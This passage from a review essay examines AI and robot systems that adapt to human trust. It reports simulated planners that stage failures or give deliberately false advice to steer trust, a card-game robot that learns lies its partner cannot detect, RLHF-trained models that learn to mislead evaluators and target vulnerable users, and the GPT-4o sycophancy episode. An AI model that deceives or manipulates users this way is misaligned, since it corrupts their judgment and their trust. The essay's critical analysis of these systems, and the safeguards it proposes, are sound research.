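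Suppose an assistant shows 70% confidence in each of 100 diagnoses and is right in 70 of them, so its confidence is accurate overall. The doctor has examined the patients, but the assistant hasn't. It is right in 45 of the 50 cases where her examination supports its advice, and in 25 of the other 50. The 70% figure is too low for the first group and too high for the second. A figure that took her own view into account would serve her better, and Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez recommend this.

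### Robots that adopt a person's values

A robot can also affect trust indirectly by adapting to what a person cares about. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Shi and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 54 people in two experiments. Participants searched a simulated town for gunmen. At each site, a drone reported the chance of a threat, and an assistant recommended whether to send in an armored robot first. Sending the robot took about 15 seconds, but participants who met a gunman without it lost health points.

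People weigh health against time differently. Suppose that an injury and a delay each cost 10 units, and that a person gives health a weight w and time a weight 1 − w. She should send the robot if the chance of a threat is above (1 − w)/w. This cutoff is 25% when w = 0.8 and 67% when w = 0.6. At a site with a 50% chance of a threat, the person with w = 0.8 should send the robot and the person with w = 0.6 should not, so the same recommendation doesn't suit both.

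The assistant's software inferred w from each choice by Bayesian updating. It used the Beta model for trust and counted a recommendation as a success if it turned out at least as well as the alternative by the person's own weights. Bhat and colleagues compared three versions:

- one that assumed the person's weights were the same as its own
- one that learned her weights and used them to predict her trust and behavior, but still recommended what suited its own weights
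- one that learned her weights and adopted them

In the first experiment, the software began with a good guess about people's weights, based on earlier participants. Adopting the person's weights then improved neither trust nor team performance. In the second, the software began by treating every weight as equally likely. The version that adopted the person's weights gained more trust and agreement, and people thought the team did better, but objective team performance stayed the same.

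Adapting to users' values helped only when the designers had no good starting guess, and it improved people's opinion of the system more than their performance on the mission. One likely reason is that an assistant that shares a person's priorities mostly recommends what she would have done anyway, so she agrees with it more often but makes much the same decisions. A modest gain in performance could also have gone undetected, because only 54 people were spread over two experiments and three versions of the system.

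### What simulated users can show

Much of the evidence for trust-aware planners comes from simulated people. In *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024) first ran the town search with simulated people who gained and lost trust by the Beta model and accepted recommendations by a fixed formula. The robot planned with the same model and formula. It had to estimate each person's settings, but the form of its model was always right.

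Such a simulation can show what its assumptions imply. In this one, mismatched values damaged trust much more when 70% of sites held a threat than when 30% did. Even with matching values, trust ended up low when the person and robot were both extremely cautious, because the robot recommended what was best on average while the person judged each recommendation by its outcome. Sending the armored robot into an empty building therefore looked like a mistake every time. This prediction is worth testing with people.

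A simulation can also rule out a policy, because a planner that does badly with simulated people who behave exactly as its model predicts is unlikely to do well with real people. Doing well in simulation is weak evidence that the planner will work with them, since it was optimized for the simulated behavior.

The same caution applies to results that describe people's failings. In *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), simulated operators followed a trust rule that the researchers chose, and they kept trusting an unreliable robot. The paper presents this as a demonstration of the risk of over-trust. The result shows that the rule produces over-trust, but not whether real operators follow it.

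Statistical significance also means little in these simulations, because researchers can run as many as they like. Chen and colleagues compared a planner that maximized reward with one that maximized trust when the robot was likely to break the glass. Over 10,000 runs each, the average rewards were −1.36 and −1.65 (p < 0.001). The test statistic implies a difference of about 0.06 standard deviations. An experiment would need more than 4,000 people per policy to have a good chance of detecting it.

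A harder simulated test would include simulated people who break the planner's assumptions, such as someone in a hurry who accepts nearly everything, however much she trusts the system. An experiment with real people is still the best check. Shu and colleagues trained explanations on a simulator of human judgment, then tested them on new people, who became more accurate.

### Null results and short sessions

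Several systems that adapted to their users during the task did not beat simpler ones. Xu's field trial of a trust-seeking controller found no significant differences in how people ranked the versions, though with 12 people it could have detected only a large effect. Modiste, the tool that learns which support suits each person, did no better on multiple-choice questions than always showing the AI's answers.

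Small experiments can also make a method look better than it is. In the 2026 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found a lopsided spread of results for teams compared with people alone, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results stay unpublished. Four of the nine experiments in the table had fewer than 30 people in at least one of their studies. The table-clearing planner's advantage looked much larger with 20 people in the laboratory than with 201 online. The use of a real robot in the laboratory may explain some of that difference, but when a study of 20 people finds a statistically significant effect, it often overestimates the size of that effect.

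The experiments in the table were also short. A typical session of Srinivasan and Thomason's science questions took 15 minutes. A planner that works by changing people's trust might have less effect over months, because each new success or failure changes trust less as people gain experience. People may also notice the pattern, such as the assistant arguing against itself whenever they give it a rating of 9, and start to discount what it shows them.

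Long use could also change people's own skills. Over 50 cases, the first estimates of Noti and Chen's participants were more and more often at least as accurate as the algorithm's, so the policy gave them less advice. Measured against what the defendants actually did, however, the first estimates improved only slightly.

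## Whether to maximize trust, performance or calibration

A team's score also depends on the goal designers gave the system, though in most of the experiments with people this choice made little difference. The table-clearing robot never dropped anything, for example, so gaining trust, scoring points and making trust more accurate all required much the same behavior. These goals conflict when the system can fail or has information the person lacks.

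Suppose that trust T runs from 0 to 1, r is the team's reward, and c is the system's real chance of success on the task at hand. Over a series of steps, a planner can pursue any of these objectives:

| Objective | What the planner does |
|---|---|
| Trust | Makes the expected total of T as large as possible |
| Performance | Makes the expected total of r as large as possible |
| Calibration | Makes the expected total gap between T and c as small as possible |

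### The case for each objective

The argument for maximizing trust assumes that people use a system more when they trust it more, and that the system does the work better than they would. Experiments support the first assumption. The second has to hold for every task the person might hand over. If the system is better only on average, full trust still beats no trust, but the person loses what she would have gained by doing some tasks herself. If a robot drops the wine glass 90% of the time, leaving the glass to it earns 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 points on average, while picking it up herself earns 0. Any increase in her trust makes that loss more likely.

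A trust-maximizing system would also respond to its mistakes with whatever best protects trust, true or not. Estimates from the delivery experiment by Mangalindan and colleagues imply that a robot designed only to make high trust more likely would deny fault when it estimated the chance of high trust at above about 42%, and give a long explanation otherwise. People in that task earned more points on average by steering the robot themselves, so the denials would also have lowered their scores.

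The argument for maximizing performance is that the team exists to do a job, so trust matters only through its effect on the job. This argument holds if the reward includes everything people care about and the planner has an accurate model of the person. Both conditions are hard to meet. A reward that covers only the session leaves out what the person believes afterwards, and a planner with a wrong model can find strategies that work on the model but not on the person.

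*Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) describes the risk that a robot will exploit people's trust. People who don't know a robot's goal tend to assume its actions are the best way to reach it. A planner that accounts for this assumption can exploit it to reach the goal more efficiently. This isn't always bad for the person, since planning for a trusting partner also made the robot more communicative and got people more involved.

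The argument for calibration is that a person who knows how often the system succeeds at each task can decide for herself when to use it. The designers then don't have to predict all her goals and write them into a reward. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) summarizes the usual view in human factors research that the aim is appropriate reliance, not trust itself. But to decide well, the person also has to know where her own judgment is weaker, as the earlier example with two kinds of case showed.

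### A robot that fails on purpose

Chen and colleagues computed what a performance-maximizing robot would do if it had a 90% chance of dropping the glass. They used the trust model they had fitted to people's ratings and choices, let the robot fail deliberately with any object, and cut the reward for carrying a bottle from 1 point to 0.3. They ran the resulting policy only in simulation, never with people. It works like this:

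1. The robot reaches for the can, as a test of the person's trust.
2. If she lets it take the can, it infers that her trust is high and fails with the bottles on purpose, which lowers her trust.
3. It then reaches for the glass, which she is now more likely to pick up herself.

If she steps in at the can, the robot infers that her trust is already low and skips the deliberate failures.

The can is a good test because, in the trust-behavior model, people's choices about it depend heavily on their trust, while their choices about a bottle reveal almost nothing about their trust.

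The robot gives up at most 0.9 points by deliberately failing with all three bottles, and it loses 7.8 points on average each time it attempts the glass. The deliberate failures therefore raise its expected reward if they make the user about 12 percentage points less likely to leave the glass to the robot. With the original reward for bottles, that drop might have to be as large as 38 percentage points.

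In the simulated comparison described earlier, this robot averaged −1.36 points, slightly better than a trust-maximizing robot's −1.65. The negative average means the strategy often failed. Assuming the robot never dropped the can, the simulated person must have let it handle the glass in at least one run in six.

The trust-maximizing robot reaches for the glass first. Trust is lowest at the start, so the person is most likely to step in then and not see the robot fail. If she doesn't step in and the robot fails, she loses less trust than she would later, because in the fitted model a failure reduces trust more when trust is higher.

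Chen and colleagues say the performance-maximizing policy calibrates trust to the robot's abilities, but this is only partly true. The deliberate failures give the person a more accurate view of the robot's ability to carry the glass but a less accurate view of its ability to carry bottles, which it does well. A model with a single trust level can't represent this difference. The researchers used failures as a signal partly because their robot arm couldn't speak. A robot that could say it usually drops glasses, or hover over the glass as the shopping robot did over items it couldn't grasp, might have the same effect without dropping anything.

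### False advice for people who do the opposite

In 2021, Guo and colleagues simulated a person and a robot searching 15 sites for threats. Before each site, the robot advises the person whether to wear protective gear. Its estimate of the danger is usually more accurate than the briefing she received. Her trust follows the Beta model, with failures weighing double, and she follows advice with a probability equal to her trust. Adding up lost health and time gives these costs:

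| | Wears gear | Goes without |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 61 | 110 |
| No threat | 50 | 6 |

The result depends on what the robot assumes she does when she rejects its advice. Suppose her trust is one third, the chance of a threat is 10%, and the robot assumes she does the opposite of what it recommends. Going without gear is the better choice, with an average cost of 16 compared with 51 for wearing it. If the robot honestly recommends going without, she will probably put the gear on, and the average cost is 39.5. Falsely recommending the gear lowers the average cost to 28, because she will probably leave it off.

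The false advice also makes her easier to steer next time. The site is empty in nine cases out of ten, so the advice looks wrong and her trust falls from 0.33 to 0.29. In this model, a person who always does the opposite of what the robot advises is as predictable as one who always obeys, so the robot pushes trust toward an extreme. Because failures count double, trust falls faster than it rises, and the robot gives false advice even to some people whose trust is slightly above one half.

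If the robot instead assumes that a distrustful person acts on her own judgment, it gives no false advice, because false advice could mislead only people who followed it. Trust is valuable here only because the robot knows more than the person. When Guo and colleagues had the planner treat the person's briefing as the accurate estimate, low trust became more valuable than high trust.

To prevent the false advice, they added a bonus for gaining trust:

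Reward at site k = task reward + 80 / (1 + e^(0.5k)) if the advice matches what is at the site

The bonus is about 30 points at the first site. In the example, honest advice is right 90% of the time and false advice 10%, so the bonus favors honesty there by 24 points, which is more than the 11.5 points that false advice saves. At the last site the bonus is about 0.04 points and there is no future trust to protect, so the robot goes back to giving false advice when trust is low.

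When trust started high, at 0.67, the bonus lowered the average score only slightly, from −798 to −801, and raised final trust from 0.60 to 0.63. The table shows the results when trust started at 0.33.

| What the robot assumes, and its reward | Score if she really does the opposite | Score if she really uses her own judgment | Final trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the opposite, task reward only | −768 | −809 | 0.22 |
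| Does the opposite, with trust bonus | −833 | −763 | 0.35 |
| Uses her own judgment, task reward only | −878 | −711 | 0.48 |

If the robot's assumption is right, adding the bonus loses 65 points, less than the 100 health points lost in one injury. The bonus also doesn't remove all the false advice. The final trust levels imply that the robot was right at about four sites without the bonus and eight with it, while an honest robot would be right at about 11.

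If the person uses her own judgment, the bonus improves the score by 46 points. The robot that gives false advice scores 110 points more than the robot in the last row when its assumption is right and 98 points less when it is wrong. The false advice is therefore worthwhile only if the designers are at least 47% sure that distrustful people do the opposite of what the robot advises. Guo and colleagues support that assumption with research on how people respond to other people, not to robots.

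### When rewarding trust rewards honesty

The table-clearing simulation gives a reason not to reward trust, while in the search simulation a trust reward fixes a fault. These results are compatible because the tasks and rewards differ. In the search, the robot has more information than the person, so the team usually does better when she follows its honest advice. In table clearing, the robot is a worse choice than the person for moving the glass. The search robot is also still rewarded for the task, while the trust-maximizing table robot is rewarded only for trust.

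The search robot can earn its bonus only by giving correct advice, because the person sees what is at each site. Rewarding trust therefore rewards honest advice, but only when the person finds out that false advice was false.

*ToP-ToM* (Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi, 2023) simulates a card game in which an opponent puts cards face down and may lie about them. A robot knows whether he is lying and advises its partner whether to challenge him. A partner with low trust in the robot tends to do the opposite of what it advises. She often can't find out whether the advice was true, because the cards stay face down unless she challenges. When she doesn't challenge, her trust doesn't change. The table counts the cases in which false advice led her to the right decision.

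| What the robot's reward includes | Partner's decisions that were right | False advice exposed when the cards turn over | False advice that stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team result only | 74% | 3,484 | 454 |
| Team result and trust | 68% | 1,338 | 1,547 |
| Team result, and trust only when it is low | 63% | 192 | 1,468 |

Rewarding trust when it was low cut cases of deception from 3,938 to 1,660, but the share that the partner couldn't discover rose from 12% to 88%. The researchers present this as a good balance between trust and performance, but the partner was right only slightly more often than with random advice (61%).

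### What calibration requires

A calibrating system has to know its reliability on each task, not just on average. Suppose the table-clearing robot always succeeds with the bottles and the can but succeeds with the glass 10% of the time, for an average of 82% over the five objects. The table uses Chen and colleagues' trust-behavior model and original rewards to compare three people whose beliefs don't change during the session.

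| Success rate she expects | Average gap from the real rates | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 82% for every object | 29 points | −1.9 |
| 10% for every object | 72 points | 1.6 |
| The real rate for each object | 0 | 4.0 |

The person with accurate beliefs about each object scores best, which supports aiming for calibration where it is achievable. But the person who expects 82% scores much worse than the one who expects 10%, although her beliefs are closer to the truth on average, because she leaves the glass to the robot 70% of the time. A calibration objective treats too much trust and too little as equally bad, even when one leads to much worse results than the other.

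The system's reliability also has to be defined by what it can do rather than how it actually performs, because otherwise it could close the gap between trust and reliability by performing badly. The search robot that gave false advice to distrustful people was right at only about four of 15 sites, so their final trust of 0.22 was roughly accurate.

*Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (Henrique, 2025) argues that there is no definitive, objective way to measure trust calibration. It proposes an indicator that learns from context when an AI's contribution deserves trust, and reports gains of 10% to 38% in reward on three datasets. The indicator gives people a guide for when to rely on the AI, but it doesn't measure how much they trust it.

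The chatbot that Ding and colleagues tested shows what can go wrong when estimates of trust and trustworthiness are both rough. The median gap between the two was 0.148, about twice the thresholds, so the chatbot would have diagnosed miscalibration in 103 of 144 steps. The researchers set the strictest threshold for the legal tasks because those carried the most risk, but these tasks would have triggered the fewest interventions per step because their gaps were smaller.

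A system's reports of its confidence can mislead if its reward depends on people using it. *The Confidence Game* (2026) studies agents that distort their stated confidence when it determines whether someone relies on them. Its experiments use mathematics questions and a simulated user who follows Bayes' rule perfectly. The possibility of such distortion is a reason to train confidence estimates separately from any reward for trust or use, as Noti and Chen did with their risk algorithm.

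People may be able to do some of the calibrating themselves. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants learned from experience to correct for AI confidence that was too high, too low or even reversed (higher when the AI was less accurate). The study suggests that designers might tolerate some miscalibration in the AI. But people can learn this only if they find out when the AI was wrong. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants without feedback showed no sign of becoming more cautious.

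Many decisions also have no known right answer to measure reliability against. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* gives the example of a hiker who asks an AI tool which of two paths to take as a storm approaches. The tool correctly identifies the shorter path and recommends it, but that path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and is hurt. The hiker was justified in trusting the tool about distance, but distance was the wrong question, and waiting or turning back might have been better.

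The paper argues that calibration suits problems whose options and outcomes people can list in advance, and that researchers have overextended it to problems where they can't. An AI may even change what the person wants while she is deciding, which changes the standard for judging it. Defenders of calibration can reply that a more exact theory of reliance would help, but the paper answers that such theories assume the problem is already settled. The paper proposes judging how people decide instead of how things turn out, and concedes that many would find this absurd if it meant calling the injured hiker's choice a success. Its objection to calibration has little force for a drone looking for potholes and much more for a chat assistant giving legal or personal advice.

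### Using one objective to limit another

Designers don't have to choose a single objective. Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, let a robot seek trust but limit how much task reward it can lose by doing so. At each step it earns

Bonus = γ · Φ(new level of trust) − Φ(old level of trust)

Here Φ is a score that the designers give to each trust state, and γ is the discount on later rewards, 0.9 in their simulation. When the planner adds up the discounted bonuses over N steps, all the scores in the middle cancel, which leaves

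Total bonus = γ^N · Φ(final trust) − Φ(initial trust)

The bonus can therefore favor one policy over another only through the trust each one ends with. If the designers keep every possible difference in γ^N · Φ(final trust) below a limit ε, the robot loses at most ε points of expected task reward.

They tested this in a search simulation where people who distrust the robot do the opposite of what it recommends. With ε at 0, the robot gave false advice whenever trust was below about one half. With ε at 30 it did so less often, and with ε at 300 it was honest in most situations. A limit of 300 is loose, since meeting a threat without gear carries a penalty of 110, although the actual loss may be much smaller than the limit. Unlike the fading bonus from 2021, this bonus is as large for right advice at the last site as at the first, so a large enough ε can also prevent false advice in the final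 interaction.

The same method can reward the robot for moving trust toward a target instead of raising it. Guo and colleagues give the rule for this but simulate only the version that raises trust. In their model, only failures lower trust, so the target-based reward would favor wrong advice when someone trusts the robot too much.

Another option is to maximize performance while limiting miscalibration, much as the lane-merging car from Mun and colleagues has a strict limit on collision risk. A strict limit on miscalibration at every moment wouldn't work, since new users often start with inaccurate trust. A more practical rule would forbid any action that the planner predicts will make a person's trust in the system for any task less accurate.

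Under that rule, the table-clearing robot could start with the bottles to show what it can do, but couldn't drop them on purpose. The search robot couldn't give false advice to a person who trusts it too little. The rule would also forbid the inflated confidence figures that Vodrahalli and colleagues used, even though they improved people's answers. The original figures were already close to accurate, with an average calibration error of 0.074, so inflating them made them less accurate.

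Such a limit would be stronger than the calibration bonus for the shopping robot, which a large enough task reward could outweigh. But it would still allow some false advice. If a person trusts the search robot more than its abilities justify, a deliberately wrong recommendation could bring her trust closer to the right level and so satisfy the rule. To prevent this, designers would need a separate rule limiting the methods the robot may use.

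## When adapting to trust becomes manipulation

Any rule about which methods a trust-adaptive system may use has to specify which methods manipulate people. A system can deceive users into trusting it accurately, so the accuracy of their trust can't be the test for manipulation.

### What counts as manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, treats manipulation as a harmful kind of persuasion. Manipulation gets around a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts, whereas rational persuasion gives her facts and reasons to weigh. Deception, or deliberately causing a false belief, is one form of manipulation.

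Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, describe notions of manipulation by AI in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Combining the two accounts gives a workable definition: a system manipulates a person if it systematically changes what she believes or does by misleading her or getting around her judgment, because this serves its objective or its maker's. Four questions help in applying it:

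- **Covertness:** is she unaware of how the system is trying to influence her?
- **Reasoning:** does the influence mislead her or get around her judgment?
- **Interest:** does it serve someone else at her expense?
- **Incentive or intent:** does the system's reward favor the influence, or did its designers choose it for that effect?

Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation must be covert. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* defines online manipulation as covert influence that exploits weaknesses in a person's decision-making. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists nagging as a manipulative tactic, and nagging is hard to miss. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a good but imperfect sign of manipulation. The encyclopedia's list also includes making someone doubt her own judgment so that she relies on another's advice,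 which an assistant built to raise trust could easily do.

Defining manipulation as bypassing reason also has counterexamples. A politician who quotes scripture to seem like his religious voters manipulates them, but he needs them to reason from the quotation to a conclusion about him. The rival "trickery" account covers this case because it defines manipulation as trying to make someone violate what the manipulator considers the norms of belief, desire or emotion. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this the most influential account but argues that it also fails.

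Scholars disagree about whether manipulation has to be harmful, because some of it seems to benefit people. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Process harm occurs when manipulation undermines a person's reasoning, whatever happens next, while outcome harm depends on whether the attempt works and leaves her worse off. Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system if it can be understood as planning how its behavior affects an objective. They make no claim about machine minds and still hold the designers responsible.

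Under their test, a system has an incentive to influence something about a person, such as her trust, if it can raise its reward by changing that thing. The table-clearing planner has such an incentive even though its reward doesn't include trust, because trust affects whether the person steps in. That alone doesn't make it manipulative. When the robot moves the bottles first, the person sees real successes and can draw her own conclusions.

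### Four cases

The table applies the four questions to a robot that fails on purpose, as in the simulation by Chen and colleagues, and to the false "thinking" message and the counter-explanations that Srinivasan and Thomason tested. It also applies them to a hypothetical assistant that hides its doubts to keep a subscriber.

| Case | Covert | Gets around her reasoning | Serves others at her expense | Incentive or intent |
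|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot fails on purpose so that trust falls to the right level | Yes | Yes, with false evidence | No, they share a score | Yes, the planner chooses failure because it lowers trust |
| False "AI is thinking" message | Yes | Yes, with a false statement | No, it was meant to help her | Yes, the designers' |
| Counter-explanation shown because trust is high | Partly, since she doesn't know why it appears | No, if the reasons are sound | No | Yes, the designers' |
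| Assistant hides doubts to keep a subscriber | Yes | Yes, by leaving out what she needs | Yes | Yes, if its reward or instructions favor retention |

The deliberate failure gives the person a more accurate view of the robot's skill with the glass, but it does so with staged evidence. If trust calibration were measured only for the glass, the result would count as a success.

The false message is a milder deception for the same purpose. Srinivasan and Thomason hoped the message would raise users' trust when it was too low by making them believe the assistant was reasoning more deeply. But they also advise designers not to manipulate users by misrepresenting the AI's beliefs, and the message comes close to doing that.

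The counter-explanation is the only one of the four that isn't clearly manipulative, but the reasons written in advance could raise doubts about an answer in which the assistant was 95% confident. The version tested with a real language model is easier to defend because the doubt it reported came from the model's own reasoning.

A useful check is whether the method would still work if the person knew about it. A counter-explanation passes because the person can still weigh the reasons it gives. If a robot drops a bottle on purpose, though, someone who knows the failure was staged learns nothing about the robot's skill. The check doesn't catch open pressure such as nagging, so passing it isn't enough.

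### Robots that exploit people's assumptions

The staged failure works because people take a robot's behavior at face value. Losey and Sadigh model this assumption in a two-player game. The robot and the person each have an objective, but only the robot knows both, so the person infers the robot's objective from its actions. A trusting person assumes that the robot acts as it would if she already knew its objective, so she doesn't consider that it might be acting to influence her.

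In their example, a robot and a person set a table in two rounds. Each can carry up to two plates a round, but they can't carry plates at the same time. Each earns a point for every plate on the table at the end. For carrying n plates in a round, the robot loses 0.2n² points and the person loses 0.25n² points.

| | Robot carries | Person carries | Robot's score | Person's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
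| Person knows the robot's cost | 4 plates | 0 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Person takes its actions at face value | 1 plate | 2 plates | 2.8 | 2 |

A straightforward robot brings two plates whenever its constant is below one third, since the second plate adds one point and subtracts three times the constant. When the robot brings only one, the trusting person concludes that carrying is hard for it and brings two herself. Compared with bringing two, the robot gains 0.4 points, she loses 2, and the table has three plates instead of four.

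Suspicion protects her only if she also has independent knowledge of the robot. A fully rational person who starts out confident that carrying is easy for the robot sees through the trick and scores 4. One who has almost no idea how hard it is for the robot still carries the two plates and scores 2.

Misleading behavior can also benefit both sides. In a simulation of a robot and a person pushing a table to a goal, the robot first pulled the table the wrong way, which convinced the simulated person that it put more weight on saving effort than she had thought. She took over more of the work, and both did better than when the robot only pushed toward the goal. When the simulated people didn't learn from the robot's actions as it assumed, this strategy could do worse than the simpler ones.

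Losey and Sadigh then tested the idea with ten volunteers, who used a keyboard to balance a simulated pendulum together with a virtual robot. The robot's objective also rewarded getting the person more involved. Each volunteer did five trials with a robot that always helped and five with one that deliberately unbalanced the pendulum at the start.

With the second robot, people spent significantly more of the time steering (p < 0.001), and the pendulum stayed upright for significantly less time (p < 0.05). They also misjudged the robot. Their average rating of whether its goal was to keep the pendulum upright was 3.45 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.60 for the first robot, although they felt they understood both robots' goals about equally well.

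The study is better evidence that people were misled than that misleading them made them work harder, because an unbalanced pendulum needs more steering whatever they believe. The second robot also followed a simple rule inspired by the game, without estimating trust. Losey and Sadigh see a use for such robots in rehabilitation, where machines often help patients too much. The method wouldn't be covert if patients agreed beforehand that the robot would sometimes work against them, as pilots in a flight simulator accept that the instructor will stage failures.

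### What happens when people find out

Yu and colleagues warn that trust will collapse when people discover that a robot has given them false advice, which is why their card-playing robot learned to prefer lies that stay hidden. But they assumed this collapse, and nothing like it happens in their simulation. When the partner challenges the opponent against the robot's advice and turns out to be right, the model adds 0.8 units of bad experience, the same amount it adds if the robot made an honest mistake. If her trust rests on 4 units of good experience and 6 of bad, it falls from 0.40 to 0.37.

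A person who discovers a lie would probably react more strongly, because a lie is evidence about motives as well as skill. The pendulum study is consistent with this, since people concluded that the robot had a different goal from theirs. But nobody told them about the robot's strategy, so the study doesn't show how they would have reacted to learning that it had misled them on purpose. If the reaction is severe, a planner trained on the milder rule will underestimate how much trust is lost when a person discovers deception.

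### Commercial incentives and training on approval

A company that sells an assistant can profit from trust the assistant doesn't deserve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a subscription costs $20 a month, and that 6% of subscribers cancel each month if the assistant states its doubts but only 5% if it hides them. The average subscriber then pays $333 before canceling if the assistant states its doubts and $400 if it hides them, so hiding doubts earns the company $67 more per subscriber.

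A company has less to gain from hiding its assistant's doubts if users discover the errors and leave. Experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that users often won't do so unless they learn the right answers. Competition will therefore discourage hiding doubts least on questions that users can't check. Incentives also differ between markets. Srinivasan and Thomason point out that a company selling an assistant to clinicians may worry more about over-reliance, because it could be liable for the result.

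A system can learn to manipulate its users without anyone at the company choosing that. Carroll and colleagues warn that training on approval, clicks or viewing time can reward manipulation, and that planning over a longer period gives a system more opportunities for it, because many small steps can achieve what a single step can't.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a 2024 study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, tested the argument on language models. It used reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. The models became better at convincing evaluators who had limited time but no better at the tasks. The rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on reading questions and 18.3% on programming problems.

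In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. Because the users were simulated, the result shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often that happens in products.

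In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. The company said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together with other changes, had weakened the reward that kept sycophancy in check. The update had done well in automated tests and in trials with small groups of users, although some expert testers thought the model's behavior seemed slightly off.

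Users may trust a system more when it behaves this way. Later in 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that people discussing personal conflicts rated sycophantic answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Judged by trust ratings alone, this would have looked like an improvement, but the sycophantic answers also left people more convinced that they were in the right.

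By 2026, Akbulut and colleagues were testing directly for manipulation, with 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Google's Gemini 3 Pro could manipulate when researchers prompted it to, and it changed people's beliefs and behavior in conversations about policy, finance and health. The researchers gave the model a hidden goal in each of these conversations, so the results measure what it can do under instruction more than what users normally encounter.

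None of these systems needed an explicit estimate of trust. No widely used chat assistant is publicly known to keep one, though some could do so without disclosing it. Srinivasan and Thomason write that language models currently respond without considering user trust. A model trained on approval could also learn to respond to signs of trust without an explicit estimate.

### Misleading explanations and people who already trust AI

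Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, examined what someone could achieve by controlling only an assistant's explanations. They gave 205 people 40 questions each. The assistant answered 10 correctly, with valid explanations, and 30 incorrectly, with explanations that a language model had written to justify the wrong answers. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what they had based it on. In about 65% of cases, they said it was the explanation.

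| Average trust | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rating based on the explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| Rating based on the person's own knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 |
| People who began with high trust in AI | 4.61 | 5.78 |
| Questions on biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |

People who relied on the explanation hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Participants who began with high trust in AI rated wrong answers higher than others did. But their trust also fell the most, by 1.17 points, when the answer was wrong, so they weren't accepting everything. In medicine and health, people trusted the wrong answers more than the right ones.

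The explanations that best preserved trust in wrong answers mostly combined a neutral tone with citations, statistics or equations. Flattery did worse than a neutral tone in most subjects. This seems to conflict with Cheng and colleagues' result, but their participants were discussing their own conduct, where praise is more welcome than in an answer to an exam question.

Fan and colleagues did not adapt the explanations to anyone's trust, so their study can't show how much a trust estimate would help a manipulator. It also measured stated trust, not what people would do with the answers. A trust estimate could identify people who are likely to accept a wrong answer, though knowing which topics they can't judge for themselves might be just as useful to a manipulator.

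Average trust fell from 4.1 after one "detected" misleading explanation to nearly 2 after ten in a row. But the researchers counted an explanation as detected whenever the person's rating was 3 or lower. Long streaks therefore come partly from people who give low ratings anyway, so the decline is weak evidence of what happens when someone learns of a deception.

### Safeguards and their weaknesses

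The simplest safeguard is to tell users that the system models their trust, as Srinivasan and Thomason recommend. This makes the adaptation less covert, but users still won't know from one notice at the start why a particular explanation has appeared. They may also change their ratings once they know the consequences. Someone who dislikes counter-explanations can report a trust of 8 instead of 9 to avoid them, and the assistant then no longer gets an accurate rating.

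Consent requires that people know what the system may do and are able to refuse, so agreeing to "personalization" isn't consent to staged failures. An employee whose manager has installed the system may not feel free to say no. A real choice requires a version that works well without the trust estimate, and maintaining that version costs money.

Designers can also prohibit some actions regardless of how much the system estimates that a user trusts it. A reasonable minimum would forbid false statements, staged failures, and confidence figures that differ from the system's own estimate of its confidence. Such rules are easier to check than a general ban on manipulation. But a system could still mislead people by choosing which true statements to present, and its planner may later find a method of manipulation that the rules don't cover.

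Excluding trust from the reward can leave the incentive to influence it in place. The simulated robots that failed on purpose and gave false advice were maximizing task reward alone. Carroll and colleagues describe a stronger option, hiding the incentive by having the system plan as though its actions couldn't change certain things about the person.

A planner that treated trust as fixed would have no reason to drop bottles to lower it, but it would also have no reason to start with the bottles to build trust, which gave the table-clearing robot its advantage. It could still exploit people's existing level of trust. The search robot's false advice to distrustful people benefited the robot at the current site, even without counting any effect on later trust.

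To test for problems the other safeguards miss, an auditor could give the system the same case twice, with the trust estimate set to low and then to high. The amount of explanation may change, but the recommended answer and the stated confidence should not. This works only if the system has an explicit trust estimate that the auditor can set. With a model trained on approval, auditors would have to pose as different kinds of users, and they could easily miss problems that affect few people. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a random sample of 100 users has a 13% chance of including none of them.

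Auditors can't rely on counting manipulative tactics instead of measuring their effects. Akbulut and colleagues found that how often the model used such tactics did not consistently predict how much it influenced people. Asking people whether they felt manipulated is also unreliable. Carroll and colleagues note that people can be mistaken about how a system works, and that the question itself may prompt them to say yes.

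### What European law implies

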